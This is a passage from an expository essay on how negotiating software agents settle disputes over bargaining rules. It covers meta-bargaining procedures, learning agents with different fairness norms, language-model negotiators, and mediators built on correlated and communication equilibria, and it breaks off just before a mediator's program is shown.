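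Both agents would do better by agreeing on either rule, and neither would then gain by switching alone. But they prefer different rules, so they now have to bargain over which one to use. This might be easier, since they have only two options left to argue about. On the other hand, Agent 1 is risking at least 6 units to gain another 0.86.

### Van Damme's procedure

*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) proposes a "meta-bargaining game" to settle such disputes. Each player submits a bargaining rule and claims the payoff that the rule gives it. If the claims are incompatible, the procedure removes every deal that would give a player more than it claimed, then applies the same two rules to the remaining deals. This produces new claims, and the process repeats if they are still incompatible.

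Here is what happens when Agent 1 submits the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and Agent 2 submits the Nash rule.

| Stage | Most Agent 1 can get | Most Agent 2 can get | Agent 1's claim | Agent 2's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 6.86 | 4 |
| 2 | 6.86 | 4 | 6.40 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 4 | 6.19 | 4 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 4 | 6.10 | 4 |
| Limit | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule depends on the best payoff each agent could get. After the first stage, Agent 1's best payoff has fallen from 12 to 6.86 and Agent 2's from 6 to 4. Agent 1's fall is proportionally larger, so the rule now gives it less, and its claim drops to 6.40. That lowers its best payoff again. Its claim approaches 6, with the excess roughly halving at each stage.

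Agent 2's claim stays the same at every stage because the Nash rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and the deal it first selected, (6,4), remains available. Agent 2 therefore gets 4 by submitting the Nash rule, and Agent 1 gets no more by submitting the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule than by submitting the Nash rule too.

Van Damme proved that this holds much more generally, when the players may submit any rule that is Pareto-optimal, symmetric, scale invariant and risk sensitive. Risk sensitivity means an agent does not lose when its opponent becomes more afraid of risk, as in the tariff example from the first section. Among these rules, only the Nash rule is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

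The restriction excludes the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, which are not scale invariant. Without it, the procedure can get stuck. If Agent 1 submits the Nash rule and Agent 2 the egalitarian rule, they claim 6 and 4.5. Both rules satisfy independence, and removing the deals above those claims leaves both chosen deals available, so the claims stay at 6 and 4.5. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) solves this problem with a game in which players can submit any bargaining rule. The Nash rule still wins, and the result holds for any number of players.

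In *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out that the procedure can miss Pareto-optimal deals. In the example, agents that each submit the rule favoring the other get the wasteful (6, 3.43), as they do in the demand protocol. Self-interested agents would avoid this, but agents that sincerely believe in their rules might not. Naeve-Steinweg proposes a modified procedure with better properties, under which the Nash rule still wins.

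### Other procedures have other winners

Other changes to the procedure lead to other rules. In 1988 Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is an equilibrium in every problem. Chun's version can also miss Pareto-optimal deals, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (2003) improves on it while still leading to the same rule. The working paper *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's procedure so that only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every problem.

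All of these derive from van Damme's procedure. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) instead improves the disagreement point step by step until it reaches a Pareto-optimal deal. A simple procedure of this kind would guarantee each agent the smaller of the two amounts that the submitted rules give it. In the dispute between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, this guarantees 6 to Agent 1 and 3.43 to Agent 2. The remaining Pareto-optimal deals lie on a straight line between (6, 4) and (6.86, 3.43). Both rules pick the midpoint of this line, so the agents agree on (6.43, 3.71).

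The table compares the three ways of handling the agents' choices.

| Agent 1 submits | Agent 2 submits | Demand protocol | Van Damme's procedure | Guaranteed minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.86, 3.43) | (6.86, 3.43) | (6.86, 3.43) |
| Nash | Nash | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash | (0, 0) | (6, 4) | (6.43, 3.71) |
| Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6, 3.43) | (6, 3.43) | (6.43, 3.71) |

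Under van Damme's procedure, Agent 2 does better by submitting the Nash rule whatever Agent 1 submits, so the outcome is (6,4). With guaranteed minimums, each agent does better by submitting the rule it prefers, and the outcome falls between the ones the two rules would give. This is better for Agent 1, but it also gives both agents a reason to look for the most one-sided rule they can get accepted.

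Negotiations with explicit offers are just as sensitive to procedure. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) studies a negotiation in which players can revise their claims to reach a compromise or make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The equilibrium is the Nash deal if the procedure allows no revisions and the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal if it allows all revisions. In *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), a player offers a set of deals, and a player who rejects it must counter with a set at least as large. Every equilibrium of this procedure leads to what the paper calls a "compromise solution".

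### Who chooses the procedure?

These results give those who favor fixing the rule at design time a strong argument. The agents can't settle a dispute about rules without a procedure, and the procedure decides which rule wins. If they disagree about the procedure, they need another procedure to choose it, and so on. This regress has to stop at something that was already in place before the agents met.

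Letting the agents choose at run time may therefore only move the conflict to the choice of procedure. In the running example, a company that expects to be in Agent 1's position will argue for Chun's procedure, because it leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives that company more than the Nash or egalitarian rule. A company in Agent 2's position will want the version in which the egalitarian rule wins. Once the companies agree on a procedure, they can predict which rule their agents will submit, so they could install that rule directly.

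An experiment with people supports the argument. Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, had 300 students in Spain play in groups of three. The students were dividing 20 units of money, to which they had claims of 49, 46 and 5. This differs from the bargaining problems above because the players have claims, but the players again had to choose between rules:

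- Equal awards gives everyone the same amount, up to their claim: 7.5, 7.5 and 5.
- The proportional rule divides the money in proportion to the claims: 9.8, 9.2 and 1.
- Equal losses makes everyone's shortfall the same, as far as possible: 11.5, 8.5 and 0.

Each player has a different favorite rule. The experiment used three procedures for settling disagreements, including one by Chun that, much like van Damme's, reduces the players' claims until the rules agree. Under each procedure, one player can force its preferred outcome. The students quickly noticed this, and between 96 and 98 percent of the games ended with the division that the procedure favored. The results were about the same whether the students had heard a story about a bankrupt bank or had seen only a table of payoffs.

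The best reply to the regress argument comes from the same experiment. Herrero and colleagues added a fourth procedure that doesn't favor any rule. Each player names a rule, and a player whose rule gets the most votes receives the share it prescribes. Everyone else gets nothing and pays a small fine. Any rule can win if everybody names it, so theory doesn't predict which one will.

The students nevertheless converged on the proportional rule. Among those who had heard the bankruptcy story, all three players agreed on it in 55 percent of the first ten rounds and 89 percent of the last ten. Among those who had not, the figures were 28 and 66 percent. The students almost never agreed on either of the other rules. So a regress can end harmlessly with a neutral procedure if the agents already share a sense of which rule is the obvious one.

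It is less clear how widely this reply applies. The proportional rule was the favorite of the player with the middle claim and the second choice of the other two, so it may have won because it was the natural compromise. The students also had twenty rounds to learn, and a third of the late games without the story still ended in no agreement. Herrero and colleagues mention another experiment, by Gächter and Riedl (2004), in which pairs of people bargained freely. People who filled in a questionnaire for that study preferred the proportional rule, but the agreements were closer to equal awards. Bargainers may therefore not settle on the rule that seems obvious to an observer.

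A shared rule can also arise without a vote. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost-minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) models a society whose members can sometimes impose an outcome that violates a social norm, but only at a cost. Some norms are easier to sustain because people have less reason to violate them. The easiest norm to sustain may be the Nash rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule or an equal split of the money, depending on what it takes to impose an outcome.

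I think it follows that something has to be in place before the agents meet, but that it needn't come from a committee.

 A common culture can do the job for people. Whether it can for programs depends on what the programs have learned, and from whom.

### Agents that learned separately

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when learning programs with different norms meet. In their simplest game, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, they get (4,1), if both choose S, they get (2,2), and if they choose differently, they get nothing. The utilitarian rule picks (4,1) and the egalitarian rule picks (2,2). The Nash rule, which maximizes the product of the players' payoffs, picks a fair coin toss between the two deals, because the average payoffs of (3, 1.5) have a product of 4.5, while each deal alone has a product of 4. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also picks the coin toss.

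Impartial principles rule out some deals. If the choice were between (15,10) and (1,11), a player who held out for (1,11) could not cite any impartial principle in its favor. But with (4,1) and (2,2), each player can defend its favorite in good faith.

The programs played this game repeatedly, and also a more complicated one where they move around a grid and collect coins. Some coins give a reward only if both players step on them together, and these benefit one player more than the other. A player can collect the other coins alone if they match its color. The players get the highest combined reward by always collecting the joint coins. A fairer arrangement lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin of its own color without retaliation.

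Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each program accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other program learns, and nobody specifies which deal it should aim for. In amTFT, a version of tit-for-tat, the designer chooses a measure of welfare. The program learns one strategy that maximizes this measure when both players cooperate and another that punishes the opponent. It cooperates until it detects a defection, then punishes for a while. Some amTFT programs maximized the total payoff, while others maximized the total minus a penalty for inequality.

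For comparison, the programs also played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which each have only one obvious way to cooperate. Programs from separate training runs usually cooperated in these games. In the two bargaining games, separately trained programs that shared a norm did slightly worse than programs that had trained together, and those with different norms did much worse.

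The scores for amTFT in the coin-collecting bargaining game run from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result by at least one of the two measures of welfare.

| Norms of the two programs | Score |
|---|---|
| Both maximize the total | 0.82 |
| Both penalize inequality | 0.95 |
| Different norms | 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player has which norm |
| Both programs can use either norm | 0.91 |

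So different norms can make cooperation fail, but they don't always. The LOLA results for this game are less informative, because nearly all the programs learned something close to the egalitarian outcome. Stastny and colleagues labeled the ones slightly nearer to the highest total payoff "utilitarian", and these cooperated with the others fairly well.

The amTFT programs failed for a different reason in each game. In the B-or-S game, a program had no way to respond to an opponent with a different norm, so it kept playing as before. In the coin game, it sometimes wrongly treated the other norm as cheating and punished an opponent whose norm was also meant to be fair.

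Stastny and colleagues' remedy is a "norm-adaptive" program, which has a list of acceptable norms instead of just one. It starts with one norm and picks again at random from the list if the opponent seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behavior it classifies as defection. Two programs with the same two norms on their lists have an even chance of matching each time they pick, so they should agree quickly. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one program adaptive raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which program was changed. In the B-or-S game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no norm in common.

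### The price of flexibility

An adaptive program is easy to exploit. If it accepts two norms and meets a program that accepts only one, it ends up following the other program's norm. Suppose the companies in the B-or-S game have to decide how flexible their agents will be. Ignoring the rounds lost before the agents agree, the payoffs are:

| | Agent 2 accepts only (2,2) | Agent 2 accepts both deals |
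|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 accepts only (4,1)** | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| **Agent 1 accepts both deals** | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) on average |

Each company wants a stubborn agent if the other's is flexible, and a flexible agent if the other's is stubborn. Stastny and colleagues note that companies have a reason to add norms to their lists because they fear ending up with nothing. But a company that can convince its rivals that its agent will never budge has a reason to keep its list short, and if both companies try this, their agents get nothing.

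Better engineering can't remove this tradeoff entirely. Suppose Agent 1 plays its part of an equilibrium that leads to (4,1), and Agent 2 plays its part of one that leads to (2,2). Agent 1 can't get more than 2, or it would have a reason to deviate from the (2,2) equilibrium. For the same reason, Agent 2 can't get more than 1. The most they can get is (2,1), which is far better than nothing but worse than a deal that both could have accepted. An agent that does better than this against opponents with other norms is no longer playing an equilibrium strategy, so some opponent can exploit it. This is true even if the agents can talk to each other first.

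The programs in these experiments also knew each other's payoffs exactly. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because real agents may have reasons to misreport their preferences. They suggest that future agents might discuss the principles themselves, for example by debating which axioms a bargaining rule should satisfy.

### Language models with different norms

Language models make such discussions possible, and recent experiments show that they follow norms of their own when they negotiate. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and Bayesian agents in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents, which calculate their moves from probabilities, pushed hard for gains and often rejected offers. People made concessions because they cared about fairness. The language models traded cautiously and accepted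 most offers.

Total gains could be similar even when the agents behaved very differently. A company that tests its agent only by total gains may therefore not learn which norm the agent follows until the agent meets one that follows a different norm. Accepting most offers is also a risky way to be flexible, for the reason given above.

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) study something closer to a debate about principles in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*. Two language-model agents spend three rounds arguing about how a hospital should divide scarce resources, such as three intensive-care beds and two ventilators, among eight patients. One agent consults documents that set out an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism. The other has either no assigned theory or instructions to favor certain demographic groups over medical need.

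The final allocation sometimes met standards of fairness that neither agent would have met alone. An agent with an ethical theory could moderate a biased partner's proposals, though it didn't fully convert the partner. Agents didn't reliably stick to the theories they had been given, so a company can't assume that its agent will defend the norm the company chose.

This is encouraging evidence that agents can resolve a difference in principles by arguing. But the agents had no stake in the result, since the beds went to patients and neither agent lost anything if they failed to agree. Agent 1 in the running example, by contrast, would lose 0.86 units by being persuaded. The experiment also used Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which are well behind current models and may argue differently.

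*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) is more pessimistic about what agents learn. It reviews earlier experiments and concludes that training alone cannot reliably make agents follow a norm, so a separate mechanism must enforce the norm while they negotiate. The results of those experiments are mixed. In one, training a model to maximize its own reward eliminated the even treatment of the two sides, but in another, a better sequence of training tasks nearly restored it. In a third, agents reached equitable splits when a market rewarded them for it. These results are good evidence that training can fail, but they don't show that enforcement is always necessary.

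Enforcing a norm during a negotiation also raises again the question of who chose it. In one study in the review, by Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi, a third party enforced the norm. Unfair outcomes were more common when agents were prompted to pursue reward aggressively, and the third party's enforcement reduced but did not eliminate them.

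## Using a mediator that recommends actions

A third party can be useful without enforcing anything, as long as the moves it recommends to the players are self-enforcing. Robert Aumann introduced the theory of such recommendations in 1974. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates it with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to yield or dare.

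| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | (6, 6) | (2, 7) |
| **Player 1 dares** | (7, 2) | (0, 0) |

Each player wants to dare if the other yields, and to yield if the other dares. The outcomes (7,2) and (2,7) are therefore both Nash equilibria, and the players disagree about which is better. In a third equilibrium, each player yields at random with probability 2/3. Daring and yielding then both have an average payoff of 4.67. This equilibrium treats the players alike, but one time in nine they both dare and get nothing.

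### A lottery that both players obey

A mediator can improve on this in four steps.

1. The mediator announces a lottery over joint plans. Here, three plans have a probability of one third each: both players yield, only Player 1 dares, or only Player 2 dares.
2. The mediator draws one plan in secret.
3. The mediator tells each player only that player's own part of the plan.
4. The players choose their moves, and may ignore what they heard.

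If Player 1 hears "dare", Player 2 must have heard "yield", because only one of the three plans has Player 1 dare. Player 1 gets 7 by daring and would get 6 by yielding, so Player 1 obeys. If Player 1 hears "yield", two equally likely plans are possible, and Player 2 dares in one of them. Yielding gives Player 1 either 6 or 2, which averages 4, while daring gives 7 or 0, which averages 3.5, so Player 1 obeys again. The same reasoning applies to Player 2, and each player gets 5 on average.

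A lottery that passes this test is a correlated equilibrium. To write the test in general, let p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) be the probability of the plan in which player i plays aᵢ and the others play a₋ᵢ, and let uᵢ be player i's payoff. For every player i, every action aᵢ that the mediator might recommend and every alternative bᵢ, the lottery must satisfy

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the others might play. Dividing by the total probability that player i hears aᵢ gives its average gain from obeying, given what the recommendation reveals about the others. For a player who hears "yield" in the example, the sum is ⅓ × (6 − 7) + ⅓ × (2 − 0), or one third.

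Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, give a formula for the lottery with the highest total payoff in games like this. Here, that lottery tells both players to yield half the time and tells each to dare alone a quarter of the time, for an average of 5.25 each. A player told to yield is then indifferent between yielding and daring. The one-third lottery has a slightly lower average payoff, but a player told to yield does half a unit better by yielding than by daring. That margin seems worth having if the mediator may have measured the payoffs slightly wrong.

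In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, no self-enforcing lottery can recommend cooperation, because defecting always gives a higher payoff and so every term in the sum for a player told to cooperate is negative. To achieve cooperation, a mediator needs more power, such as the power to play for those who hand over their moves.

### What the players should know

If the mediator announced the whole plan in Chicken, the players would no longer obey every recommendation, because each would dare on learning that both were supposed to yield. Players will follow a publicly announced plan only if it is a Nash equilibrium, so a public lottery can only randomize among Nash equilibria. A coin toss between (7,2) and (2,7), for example, gives each player 4.5. No Nash equilibrium in this game has a total above 9.33, while the one-third lottery has a total of 10. Private recommendations work because a player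 told to yield can't rule out that the other is about to dare.

Even a small amount of extra information can make a player disobey the mediator. Milchtaich (2014), in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, constructs a game in which each player is one of two types. A player who hears only its own recommendation believes with probability 0.6 that the other player is of a particular type, and obeys. If the mediator also reveals what it would have recommended to the player's other type, that probability can rise to almost 0.7, and the player is better off disobeying whenever it exceeds two thirds.

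The odds of the lottery, on the other hand, should be public. Aumann shows that recommendations can be self-enforcing merely because the players disagree about the odds. In one of his games, whatever one player wins the other loses, yet both obey because each expects to win 3. A mediator therefore has to keep the draw secret but make sure that everybody agrees on the odds.

### When players have something to report

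In Chicken, the mediator knows the payoffs, but in many negotiations it doesn't, because the players have private information about their own wishes or strength. Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges extended Aumann's idea to such cases in the 1980s. In a communication equilibrium, the players report their information to the mediator in confidence, and the mediator then recommends actions that depend on the reports.

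The mediator can often do better by passing on less precise information. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) describes an example of Myerson's in which a sender knows whether the state of the world is A or B, and a receiver must choose X, Y or Z. The two states are equally likely. The sender's payoff is listed first.

| State | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) |
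| B | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |

If the receiver believed whatever the sender said, it would choose X after hearing "A" and Z after hearing "B". In state B, the sender would then get 0 by telling the truth and 1 by lying, so it would lie. The receiver knows this, so it ignores the message and chooses Y. On average, the sender gets 1 and the receiver gets 2.

Now suppose the sender can only send a pigeon, which a hunter shoots down half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in state A and keeps it at home in state B. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver chooses X. If nothing arrives, the state is B with probability two thirds. Y and Z are then both worth 2 to the receiver, so it can choose Y. If it does, the sender in state B gets 2 by keeping the pigeon at home and only 1.5 on average by releasing it. This gives the sender a reason to be honest, and the average payoffs rise to 1.5 for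 the sender and 2.25 for the receiver.

A mediator can replace the pigeon. It asks the sender for the state, recommends Y if the answer is B, and tosses a coin to choose between X and Y if the answer is A. A receiver who hears "Y" can't tell whether the state is B, or the state is A and the coin landed on Y. That uncertainty makes the receiver willing to choose Y, which makes the sender willing to admit to B.

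A communication equilibrium must deter players from lying, from disobeying the mediator's recommendation, and from doing both together. For example, a player might understate its strength and then ignore the advice that follows. Koessler and Skreta (2026), in *Informed communication equilibrium*, state the full condition: whatever private information a player has, reporting honestly and then obeying must give it an average payoff at least as high as any false report followed by any way of responding to the recommendation.

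### The revelation principle

A mediator could communicate with the players in countless ways, including coded messages, several rounds of questions or unreliable channels. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to study them all. If any mediator can bring about an outcome in equilibrium, so can one who asks the players for their private information and then recommends actions. In this equilibrium, every player reports honestly and follows the recommendation.

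The proof starts with any mediator and any equilibrium of the game it creates, and builds the simple mediator from them. The simple mediator asks each player for its private information and works out which messages a player with that information would have sent to the original mediator in that equilibrium. It then runs the original mediator's procedure on those messages, works out how each player would have acted on the reply, and recommends that action.

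A player who lies to the new mediator gets what it would have got in the old system by behaving as if it had different information. A player who disobeys gets what it would have got by responding differently to the old mediator's reply. Since players could already do either or both in the old system without gaining, they don't gain by lying to the new mediator or disobeying it.

The principle gives a committee that wants to install a mediator at design time a list of inequalities to check in place of an open-ended search. But it only guarantees that honesty and obedience are one equilibrium. Koessler and Skreta point out that the players can always ignore the mediator and play any equilibrium of the original game.

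### Games with several stages

The outcome of a game with several stages can depend on when the mediator makes its recommendations. Forges and Ray take an example from Myerson in which Player 1 first decides whether to enter. If Player 1 stays out, both players get 3. If Player 1 enters, they have to coordinate on (7,2) or (2,7), and get nothing if they fail. If the mediator recommends a complete plan before the game starts, Player 1 will never follow a plan to enter and accept 2, because staying out gives 3. Player 2 therefore can't get more than 3. If the mediator instead waits until Player 1 has entered and then tosses a coin to choose between (7,2) and (2,7), both players get 4.5 on average. Player 1 therefore prefers to enter, and the loser of the toss still follows the recommendation because 2 is better than nothing.

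The revelation principle holds in games like this as long as the standard is Nash equilibrium. But a Nash equilibrium may depend on a threat that no rational player would carry out. Economists therefore often require a sequential equilibrium, in which players must act rationally even after something unexpected happens and must explain the surprise by small mistakes that somebody could have made. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, show that simple reports and recommendations are sometimes not enough under this standard.

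In their example, Player 1 chooses A, B or C, and the mediator then chooses A or B. Player 1 wants to choose differently from the mediator, but C's payoff is so low that Player 1 would only choose it by mistake. The mediator wants to tell Player 1 its choice in advance and have Player 1 match it. This requires a threat that Player 2 will punish a mismatch. Player 2 sees only whether the choices differ, and punishing lowers its payoff unless Player 1 chose C and then received the private signal "p" rather than "n". Player 2 is therefore willing to punish only if it is sure that both happened.

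With simple reports, the mediator could never learn the signal, because a player who chose C by mistake would report whatever made punishment least likely. Player 2 would then put the chance of "p" at one half and refuse to punish.

Sugaya and Wolitzky solve this by giving the mediator one more message, a "free pass", which means that Player 1's report will almost certainly have no consequences, so Player 1 has no reason to lie about the signal. When the mediator tells Player 2 to punish, Player 2 can believe that the mediator issued a pass by mistake and learned the truth from Player 1's report. The mediator never issues the pass in equilibrium, but the possibility of a mistaken pass makes the threat of punishment believable.

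Designers can still use the principle to find every achievable outcome by considering only honest reports and direct recommendations, provided that they leave out actions that no reasonable belief could justify. They may need an additional message to bring the outcome about. Makris and Renou (2021) apply the principle to games in which players may receive extra information at every stage, and require players to be honest and obedient only if they have been so up to that point.

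### Someone still has to choose the lottery

A game usually has many self-enforcing lotteries. These are some of the ones for Chicken.

| Lottery | Average payoffs |
|---|---|
| Only Player 1 dares, always | (7, 2) |
| Only Player 2 dares, always | (2, 7) |
| A fair coin chooses who dares | (4.5, 4.5) |
| One third each: both yield, only Player 1 dares, only Player 2 dares | (5, 5) |
| Both yield half the time, and each dares alone a quarter of the time | (5.25, 5.25) |
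| Each dares alone two fifths of the time, and both dare one fifth of the time | (3.6, 3.6) |

A self-enforcing recommendation can still be a bad one. Under the last lottery, the players collide one time in five and do worse than if each chose at random, yet neither would gain by disobeying.

Choosing a lottery is a bargaining problem in which the possible deals are the self-enforcing lotteries. Chicken is symmetric, so if both players would get the same payoff without a mediator, all four rules from the first section pick (5.25, 5.25). In the running example, the rules pick four different deals. A mediator could successfully recommend any of them in the demand protocol, and Aumann's theory gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

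### Advice, rulings and published strategies

Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* uses a game to explain why players would follow a mediator's choice when they could equally well play another equilibrium. A taxi driver and a passenger find $20 lying on the ground between them. If one claims the money and the other leaves, the claimant gets it. If both claim it, they fight and both lose. When they can keep arguing at a cost of $1 a minute, in one equilibrium each gives up at random. They then argue for almost ten minutes on average, and the expected cost cancels out the expected gain.

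A bystander with no power can prevent this by saying who should take the money. Each player expects the other to follow the advice, so each does best to follow it too. Myerson calls such a person a focal arbitrator, because the advice focuses everyone's attention on one equilibrium. A focal arbitrator who wants to be fair can toss a coin, but this works only if the loser can't demand another toss from somebody else. Myerson suggests that oracles may have served this purpose in societies that believed a god would not answer the same question twice. The makers of negotiating software would need a substitute, such as a standard that specifies which random draw counts.

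In *A Model of Bargaining with the Possibility of Arbitration*, Manzini and Mariotti (1997) study an arbitrator who can impose a deal only if both sides consent. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and both lose from delay. A player who rejects an offer can also suggest arbitration, and both know how the arbitrator would divide the pie. If arbitration is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which the players immediately agree on almost exactly the arbitrator's division, however lopsided it is, even though the player who does badly could refuse arbitration.

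This happens because arbitration saves time. Suppose the arbitrator would give one player the whole pie, and each round of delay shrinks the pie by a tenth. Without arbitration, that player couldn't credibly reject an offer of 95 percent, since a counteroffer a round later would be worth at most 90. With arbitration, the player can reject the offer and suggest arbitration in the same round. The other player gains nothing by refusing, because it expects to face the same demand a round later. Such lopsided outcomes are only one of several possibilities. If arbitration costs almost nothing, the arbitrator's division is the only equilibrium when it gives each player between about 47 and 53 percent.

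Manzini and Mariotti note that Myerson's focal arbitrator selects one of the equilibria that already exist, while their own arbitrator has binding powers and so changes which deals are equilibria. They conclude that the axioms behind a bargaining rule can both describe an arbitrator's principles and predict what people agree on without going to arbitration. If that is right, two companies could adopt a bargaining rule just by naming an arbitrator who uses it.

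When Zlotkin and Rosenschein's committee publishes a strategy with its protocol, it does something close to focal arbitration. However, it gives the same advice for every encounter and does so before the agents exist.

| | Mediator | Arbitrator | Protocol designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Provides** | Private advice on moves | A binding deal | Public rules and a recommended strategy |
| **Acts** | At run time | At run time, if both sides consent | At design time |
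| **Why agents comply** | Nobody gains by disobeying alone | The ruling binds them | Nobody gains by deviating alone |
| **Can secure cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma** | No | Yes | Only if deals are binding |

A designer can also build a mediator into the protocol. A published strategy alone can't produce the (5,5) outcome in Chicken, because it gives the agents no private signals. But a committee could choose the one-third lottery at design time and publish it as part of the protocol, along with a program that only draws from it at run time.

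Myerson gives a good reason to split the work in this way. Suppose that Player 1 can invest to make a prize more valuable before the two players decide who claims it. If Player 2 can choose afterwards which equilibrium they play, it will always award itself the prize. Player 1 expects this and invests nothing, so Player 2 gets a less valuable prize than it could have had by paying a fair price. Player 2 would be better off if it could not choose the equilibrium after the game had begun.

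### When the mediator's owner has interests of its own

Most of the theory assumes that the mediator doesn't care about the outcome. But the owner of a marketplace or messaging platform often does, and may know things the users don't. Koessler and Skreta study an owner who learns its private information first and then chooses how the mediator will collect reports and make recommendations. The players see which design the owner has chosen and may draw conclusions from the choice. They can communicate only through the mediator.

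Koessler and Skreta find a test for which communication equilibria survive. For some belief the players could hold about the owner's information, the same game without communication must have an equilibrium that leaves the owner no better off than the mediator does, whatever the owner has learned. This condition is necessary because the owner can always choose a mediator that sends no messages. It is sufficient because the players can respond to any unexpected design by ignoring it and playing that equilibrium.

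The test can rule out the design that the owner would have chosen before learning anything. In one example, a company wants to influence whether three users adopt a new technology. The state is "one" with probability three quarters and "two" otherwise, and the company learns which it is. These are its payoffs.

| | State one | State two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best design chosen in advance | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
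| No communication | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

A company that learns the state is "two" would rather stay silent, since it gets nothing from using the mediator. The users could discourage this by treating silence as a sign of state two, but then staying silent in state one would raise the company's payoff from 1 to 3. No belief about silence deters the company in both states, so the better design fails. The only payoffs still achievable are those without communication, and the company loses half a unit on average because it can choose after learning the state.

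This is a second argument for fixing the mediator at design time, and it applies even if the users trust the software completely. But it is weaker in bargaining. If talks can always collapse into the owner's worst possible outcome, the players can respond to an unwelcome design by letting talks collapse, so every communication equilibrium passes the test. In the running example, the demands of 12 and 6 form an equilibrium that gives both agents zero. If Agent 1 owned the mediator, the test would therefore not exclude any self-enforcing recommendation, even those that favor Agent 2.

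### Players who can opt out

A mediator usually needs to know how likely each kind of private information is, and needs everybody to take part. In *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015) study what is possible without these requirements. One of their examples is a phone app that recommends routes to drivers. A driver can decline to use the app, ignore its advice or try to mislead it to get a better route.

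A mediator could collect every player's report, compute an equilibrium and recommend it. If everyone takes part and reports honestly, obeying is then each player's best choice. But a game may have several equilibria, and one missing or false report might change which one the mediator computes. A player could therefore gain by staying out, even in a game where its own moves hardly affect anyone else.

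Kearns and colleagues solve this with a technique from data privacy. They add randomness to the computation so that no single player's report can change the others' recommendations much. A player who lies or opts out then faces nearly the same behavior from everyone else, and the mediator's advice was already close to the best response to that behavior. Nobody can gain more than a small amount by doing so, and this amount shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

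The result covers every game in which each player has only a small effect on any other player's payoff and has private information only about their own preferences. In general, the mediator must be able to verify the reports of the players who take part. In congestion games, where payoffs depend on how many players choose each option, the mediator can work without verification.

In exchange for this generality, the recommendations are only approximately self-enforcing, and the designer can't control which equilibrium the mediator selects. Kearns and colleagues also show that strong guarantees about total welfare would require an infeasible amount of computation. The method doesn't help two agents dividing a surplus, because each has a very large effect on the other, so it suits a city full of drivers much better than the bargaining problems of the earlier sections.

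### Computing the best recommendations

Good recommendations are fairly easy to compute for a single-stage game. Chicken needs only four obedience inequalities, one for each recommendation that each player might receive. Each inequality multiplies the probabilities by fixed numbers and adds them up, so finding the lottery with the largest total payoff is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. Maximizing the Nash rule's product of gains is somewhat harder but still practical. The main obstacle is the number of joint plans, which reaches ten billion for ten players with ten actions each.

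Games with several stages are harder, and the difficulty depends on the mediator's memory. For the common kinds of correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator only sends recommendations, finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on all large games. For communication equilibria, in which the mediator also receives and remembers reports, Zhang and Sandholm's *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* gives a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

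A more powerful mediator is easier to plan for. Zhang and Sandholm explain that a mediator that only sends recommendations acts like somebody who keeps forgetting what has happened, and these gaps in memory make planning hard. They therefore argue that many applications that researchers have described with correlated equilibrium, including negotiation and ride-sharing, should use communication equilibrium. The computation is easier still if players can withhold information but can't lie, for example because they must support each report with a document. The best equilibrium is then the solution to a linear program not much larger than the game itself.

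## Using a mediator that acts for those who delegate to it

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. As the previous section explained, a mediator that only gives advice can't help these players, because each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

A delegation mediator offers to make the move itself. Each player can still cooperate or defect on its own, or hand its move to the mediator, which has published this program:

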